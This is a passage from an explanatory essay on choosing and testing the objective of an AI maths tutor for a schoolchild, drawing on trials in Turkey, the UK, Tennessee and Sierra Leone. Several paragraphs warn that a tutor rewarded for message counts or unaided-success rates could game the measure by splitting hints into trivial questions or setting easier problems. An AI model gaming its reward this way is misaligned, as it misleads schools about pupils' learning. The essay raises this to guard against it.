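A similar test for employers is whether Leah would still benefit if she never worked for the firm or industry that helped choose the content. She would still benefit from real problems about gear ratios supplied by an engineering company, but much less from six weeks of lessons on the company's ordering system. Employers can usefully advise on examples, visit classes and offer work experience, but they should not set the reward or receive pupils' records.

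The right balance will change as Leah grows up. If she decides at 16 to become an electrician, a tutor that spends most of its time on circuits and wiring rules would be serving her own aim. The school should still require a minimum of reading and general mathematics, and ask the college which courses she could move to if she changed her mind at 17.

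## Testing the objective with real pupils and revising it

An objective that includes no aim of control, status or recruitment can still fail to help pupils. Researchers can test whether a tutor helps by assigning it to pupils at random, so that the groups they compare are otherwise alike on average. Several teams have run such trials of AI tutors in schools, and the results depend heavily on what the researchers measured and when.

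### Marks with the tutor and marks without it

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial at a high school in Turkey. Nearly a thousand pupils practised mathematics without AI, with a version of GPT-4 that worked like ordinary ChatGPT, or with a version that gave hints but not the answer. They then took a test without AI.

Practice grades were 48 per cent higher with the answer-giving version than without AI, and 127 per cent higher with the guarded one. On the test, pupils who had used the answer-giving version scored 17 per cent lower than those who had never had AI. Pupils who had used the guarded version did no better than those who had practised alone, as KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports. If pupils without AI average 10 marks in both practice and the test, the results look like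 this:

| Group | Practice marks | Marks on the test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 10 |
| Answer-giving tutor | 14.8 | 8.3 |
| Guarded tutor | 22.7 | About 10 |

A developer who rewarded practice marks would prefer either tutor to none, while one who rewarded unaided marks would reject the answer-giving tutor and have no reason yet to pay for the guarded one. The guardrails prevented most of the harm, but the large gain in practice marks disappeared once pupils worked without help. The test also didn't measure what pupils remembered months later.

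Bastani and colleagues tested GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Today's models make far fewer mathematical mistakes, so the size of the effects may have changed. But the researchers think pupils did worse because they used the AI as a crutch. A tutor that is always right is at least as tempting to copy. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a working paper from June 2026, reports broadly similar findings, according to the American think tank FutureEd, but has not yet gone through peer review.

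Google's LearnLM team and Eedi (2025), in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, looked at whether help on one topic carried over to the next. They worked with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools that use Eedi, an online mathematics platform. Over seven weeks, 91 pupils received a written hint whenever they got the first question on a topic wrong, and the other 74 chatted with a tutor instead. In each chat, a human tutor was randomly assigned either to write the messages or to approve or edit drafts from LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching.

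| Help after a mistake | Right on the same question, second try | Right on the first question of the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a human supervisor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

Pupils did better after chatting with a human tutor than after getting a hint, by about 26 percentage points when they retried the question but by only 4.5 on the next topic. A developer who rewarded corrected mistakes would therefore greatly overestimate what pupils had learned. LearnLM's lead of 5.5 points over human tutors is uncertain, because the 95 per cent interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4.

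Pupils in the chat group switched between the two kinds of tutor from session to session, so the trial could not measure the effect of working with LearnLM over time. Only 27 pupils answered the survey about their experience. The supervisors changed about a quarter of LearnLM's drafts, most often to adjust the pace, because it kept asking questions after pupils had lost patience. Leah has no supervisor at nine in the evening, so nobody would step in before the tutor asked her a third guiding question.

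Eedi's *Launched* announces a larger trial that involves 1,525 pupils over 12 weeks and uses an outside test. Eedi planned to share the results in summer 2026. A human tutor still checks every message, so the trial won't show how the AI performs alone.

### Tutors in ordinary lessons

Schools usually buy an AI tutor for a year or more and have no staff to check its messages. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, studied Khanmigo under these conditions for two years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. The non-profit Khan Academy designed Khanmigo to coach pupils without giving answers. In each school, one or two of the three year groups were randomly chosen to use Khan Academy's exercises and Khanmigo in daily sessions for pupils who were behind in mathematics. The other year groups kept their usual sessions, many of which included practice software without an AI tutor.

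The programme raised mathematics scores by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year. A standard deviation measures how widely pupils' scores are spread, and a gain of this size would move a middle-ranked pupil past two or three pupils in every hundred. The estimate was 0.02 in the first year, too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.08 in the second, when pupils practised more. Oreopoulos and Low estimate that a full second year in the sessions raised scores by 0.14.

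These gains are similar to those from Khan Academy practice without AI. The gain per hour of practice was about 0.007 standard deviations in the trial, compared with about 0.005 on average and 0.009 in the most efficient classes in earlier research on the platform without Khanmigo. The trial can't isolate Khanmigo's contribution, because pupils received the tutor and the exercises together. That contribution was probably small, since pupils rarely talked to Khanmigo. In the second year, 96 per cent of the 563 pupils whose messages the researchers could examine wrote to it at least once, but the median pupil did so in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

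The test used to measure these gains also determines which exercises the platform gives each pupil, so the exercises may have prepared pupils unusually well for that test. Oreopoulos and Low registered Tennessee's state test as a second main outcome, but those results are not yet available. Both are mathematics tests, so neither measures whether pupils became more independent or came to dislike the subject.

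Pupils in Sierra Leone used their tutor much more. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI, 2026) reports a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 classes at 12 junior secondary schools. Half the classes used Guided Learning, a teaching mode in Gemini, in half their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. The teacher introduced the topic, pupils worked on it in pairs sharing one device, and the class then discussed it. The researchers had asked for 12 hours of use, and classes averaged about 15.

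An outside company wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini. Scores in the Gemini classes rose by 0.258 standard deviations more than in the other classes, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.027 to 0.488, so the effect could be almost nothing or nearly twice the estimate. *Teaching with Gemini* equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress. That figure is so large because the benchmark assumes that pupils in low- and middle-income countries usually gain only 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations a year.

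Gains also varied widely around the average. The researchers estimate that a pupil who started one standard deviation below average gained about 0.06, while one who started the same distance above gained about 0.45. In grade 7 the estimated effect was slightly negative (−0.08), and in grade 8 it was +0.35. The trial included only 16 grade 7 classes, so the grade 7 result may not hold elsewhere, but a school buying a tutor for pupils of Leah's age should ask about it.

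Pupils took the final test when the trial ended, so it doesn't show how long the gains lasted. The researchers held focus groups with teachers but not with pupils, though the teachers described pupils rushing to class. The Gemini classes also had pair work and specially planned lessons, which may account for part of the gain. Google helped evaluate its own product, though the independent scoring reduces the risk of bias.

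### Low use and the temptation to reward engagement

A company that saw the Tennessee figures might conclude that its tutor works but pupils don't use it enough. Khan Academy redesigned Khanmigo in 2026 to start automatically during practice, because pupils were not seeking its help. A developer might also add the number of messages or minutes of use to the reward, but this would build the company's commercial interest in time spent into the training.

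Suppose the tutor earned a point for every message Leah sent. It could split one useful hint into five small questions, and she would reply "3", "yes", "12", "yes" and "4". In Tennessee, 39 per cent of pupils' messages were already bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, and only 14.5 per cent contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Training on that reward would produce more bare answers, because they are easier to get.

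The evidence that more use leads to more learning is weak. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment by Robinson and colleagues in American elementary schools, in which human tutors encouraged pupils to use a reading platform. Pupils used it more, but their achievement did not rise. Among the Tennessee pupils who had Khanmigo, those who mastered more skills each week made more progress. Once the researchers accounted for skills mastered, neither the number of chats nor the minutes of practice was associated with progress. This comparison was not randomised, so it can't show what caused the progress, but it gives developers no reason to reward minutes of practice.

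Low use of the tutor isn't always a fault. If Leah notices that she has added the denominators and corrects herself, she doesn't need to discuss it, but a tutor with a target of one message per mistake would interrupt her anyway.

Adults can instead decide how long pupils work and let the developer improve what happens in that time. This is roughly what happened in Sierra Leone, where teachers set aside lessons for Gemini and prepared the opening questions. Leah's sessions could last 20 minutes. After her second mistake on the same idea, the tutor would give her a hint or a worked example, and she would then have to solve a new problem alone. The developer could measure the share of her mistakes that she corrects without help the following week. If she makes ten mistakes and later solves six similar problems alone, the figure is 60 per cent, however many messages she sent. The difficulty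 of the problems would have to stay fixed, or the tutor could raise the figure by setting easier ones.

Even a sensible-looking measure of effort can improve without pupils learning more. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, tested practice built around mastery. It led more pupils to get three answers right in a row, but did not by itself improve their performance in later testing. The most encouraging later results came when the mastery routine included AI help, though these gains were only marginally significant and mostly on material pupils had practised.

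Another design makes learners do some work before the tutor will help. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports an experiment with 334 university students in which one group had to read independently first. A school would still have to test whether a compulsory first step would help a tired 12-year-old.

### A trial for Leah's tutor

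To test whether its tutor helps pupils solve ratio problems on their own, the school could randomly assign the 180 pupils in Leah's year to three groups: one using the AI tutor, one doing the same exercises without AI, and one doing ordinary homework. Comparing the first two groups would show what the AI adds, which the Tennessee trial couldn't show. All three groups would work for 20 minutes on three evenings a week for 12 weeks. If the tutor proved useful, the other two groups would get it afterwards.

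One school is too small for this. The 95 per cent margin of error on the difference between two groups, in standard deviations, is roughly:

1.96 × √(2(1 − *R*²) / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of pupils in each group, and *R*² is the share of the variation in final scores that a starting test predicts. If *R*² is 0.64 and each group has 60 pupils, the margin is ±0.21, about three times the yearly gain in Tennessee. With 12 schools of the same size, each group has 720 pupils and the margin falls to ±0.06. Leah's school should therefore join other schools or ask the supplier for a trial on this scale. If the trial randomly assigns whole classes instead of individual pupils, it needs even more pupils, because classmates share a teacher and tend to do well or badly together.

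Simulated pupils can't stand in for any of these children. Before the first session, the schools and an independent evaluator would agree on the outcomes:

| Outcome | How and when to measure it | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Solving new ratio and fraction problems alone | Paper tests one week and eight weeks after the last session | The eight-week test is the main outcome |
| Independence | An unfamiliar problem with a sealed hint, to see who attempts it before opening the hint | Must not get worse |
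| Judging one's own work | Each pupil's predicted mark compared with the actual mark | Must not get worse |
| Well-being | Confidential questions about sleep, dread of mathematics and pressure to practise | Must not get worse |
| Attendance | School records for the rest of the year | A sign of effects that tests miss, as in Jackson's research on teachers |

Choosing a single main outcome guards against chance results. If the evaluator compared ten outcomes for four groups of pupils, about two of the 40 comparisons would look significant at the usual 5 per cent level even if the tutor had no effect. Someone who wanted a favourable result could then publish only those two.

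The evaluator should also put the plan on a public register. The Sierra Leone researchers registered theirs on 18 September 2025 (AEA RCT Registry, *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*, 2025), before lessons with Gemini began on 6 October. They had planned to report five areas of mathematics separately but disclosed that the test had too few questions on each. Leah struggles with fractions, so her school should include enough fraction questions to score them separately.

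The independence measure matters because a tutor can raise marks while pupils become less willing to start work without it. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a study of disadvantaged students with an AI mentor that could not supply answers, suggests that this design can help pupils manage their own learning. The study also calls for longer follow-up, which is a reason to repeat this part of the trial at the end of the year.

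Pupils' own reports are more reliable on some questions than on others. In the Turkish trial, pupils who had used AI were too optimistic about how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the magazine of the business school where several of the researchers work. If Leah expects 16 marks out of 20 and gets 11, she has overestimated by 5. A larger average overestimate in the AI group would suggest that the tutor causes false confidence. Pupils are much better placed to report whether an explanation made sense or whether they dreaded the evening. Someone from outside the company should discuss this with small groups, including pupils who have stopped using the tutor, who are likely to have the most to say about its faults.

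An AI tutor could reach its target average mostly by helping pupils who would have managed anyway. The evaluator should therefore report results separately for pupils with low starting scores, pupils on free school meals, pupils with special educational needs and pupils who struggle to plan and check their own work. *Does Generative Artificial Intelligence Improve Students' Higher-Order Thinking?*, a meta-analysis of 29 experiments and quasi-experiments, found an average effect of 0.86 standard deviations for students who were good at planning and checking their work and 0.28 for those who were not.

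### Which results should change the objective

A trial can disappoint even when the objective is right. If pupils with the tutor can't solve more ratio problems alone, the school should change the tutor or stop paying for it, but helping pupils solve more of these problems alone is still a good aim. The objective needs revision when the tutor achieves it and the pupils are no better off, or when they are worse off in some way the objective doesn't cover.

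| Result of the trial | What to change |
|---|---|
| Practice marks rise, but unaided marks do not | The proxy: stop rewarding practice marks |
| Unaided marks rise after one week but not after eight | The horizon: reward later tests and return to old topics |
| Unaided marks rise, but more pupils dread mathematics or lose sleep | The objective: add or raise a floor on well-being |
| The average rises, but the weakest third gain nothing | The objective: add a minimum gain for that group |
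| Pupils do no better than with the same exercises without AI | The product: keep the exercises and drop the AI |

The schools should attach numbers to these rules in advance, and the tutor should pass only if the trial rules out harm above the limit. Suppose the schools will accept a rise in dread of mathematics of at most 0.15 standard deviations. If the trial finds a rise of 0.05, with a margin of ±0.09, the true figure probably lies between −0.04 and 0.14, so the tutor passes. A trial at one school might find the same rise with a margin of ±0.30. The company could then truthfully say that the trial had found no significant harm, but the tutor should not pass, because the true rise could still be well above the limit.

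Some results should prompt discussion rather than an automatic change. If unaided marks rise by 0.20 but pupils become slightly less willing to try an unfamiliar problem, people could reasonably disagree about whether the gain is worth the loss. The panel of teachers, parents and pupils who scored the tutors before the purchase would be a good group to consider this, because they have already weighed such outcomes against each other and would now have better evidence.

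A tutor needs a new trial when its objective is revised or its underlying model changes substantially. In Sierra Leone, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro six weeks into the lessons, so even a recent result may come from a mixture of models that no school can now buy. Because a full trial after every update would be impractical, a school could give pupils a short unaided test each term and arrange a larger trial when results change or the developer alters the reward. The evaluator should keep some test questions from the developer so that they aren't used in training.

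### Who decides, and how a child or parent can object

The independent evaluator should publish the results, including the bad ones, before the company decides whether to advertise them. The panel should then apply the agreed rules and recommend a change. The school's governors, who answer for the school, should make the decision and give their reasons. The company can explain what is technically possible but should have no vote. The governors may raise the minimum standards that a public body has set, but not lower them. If there is any serious sign of harm, the member of staff responsible for safeguarding should be able to switch the tutor off the same day.

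Before the trial, parents should consent and pupils should agree for themselves, as in Sierra Leone. If Leah's mother wants her to take part and Leah doesn't, Leah should be able to refuse. The school can require her to learn fractions, but not to be a research subject. She would get the ordinary homework, and nobody should mark her down for refusing.

Both of them also need to know what they are agreeing to. Eedi's pupils knew that their tutors might use AI, but the screen looked the same whether or not LearnLM had drafted the messages. This made the comparison fairer and was acceptable in a short trial that pupils had consented to. In everyday use, Leah should always know when she is talking to an AI.

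Suppose that in the fourth week Leah thinks the tutor keeps asking questions after she has understood. She should be able to tell a named teacher, in person or on paper. The teacher could pause her sessions that day, give her paper exercises and read through the tutoring conversation with her. If the teacher can't change the relevant setting, the school should ask the company to answer within, say, ten school days. Leah or her mother could then take the matter to a governor who had no part in buying the tutor.

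Leah's mother can also object for her own reasons, for instance because the sessions cause arguments at bedtime. If she and Leah disagree, the school should hear them separately. It should record all objections for the panel and leave them out of the reward. One objection may call only for a change to one child's sessions, but if ten pupils in different classes report the same endless questions, the panel should review the objective without waiting for the eight-week test.
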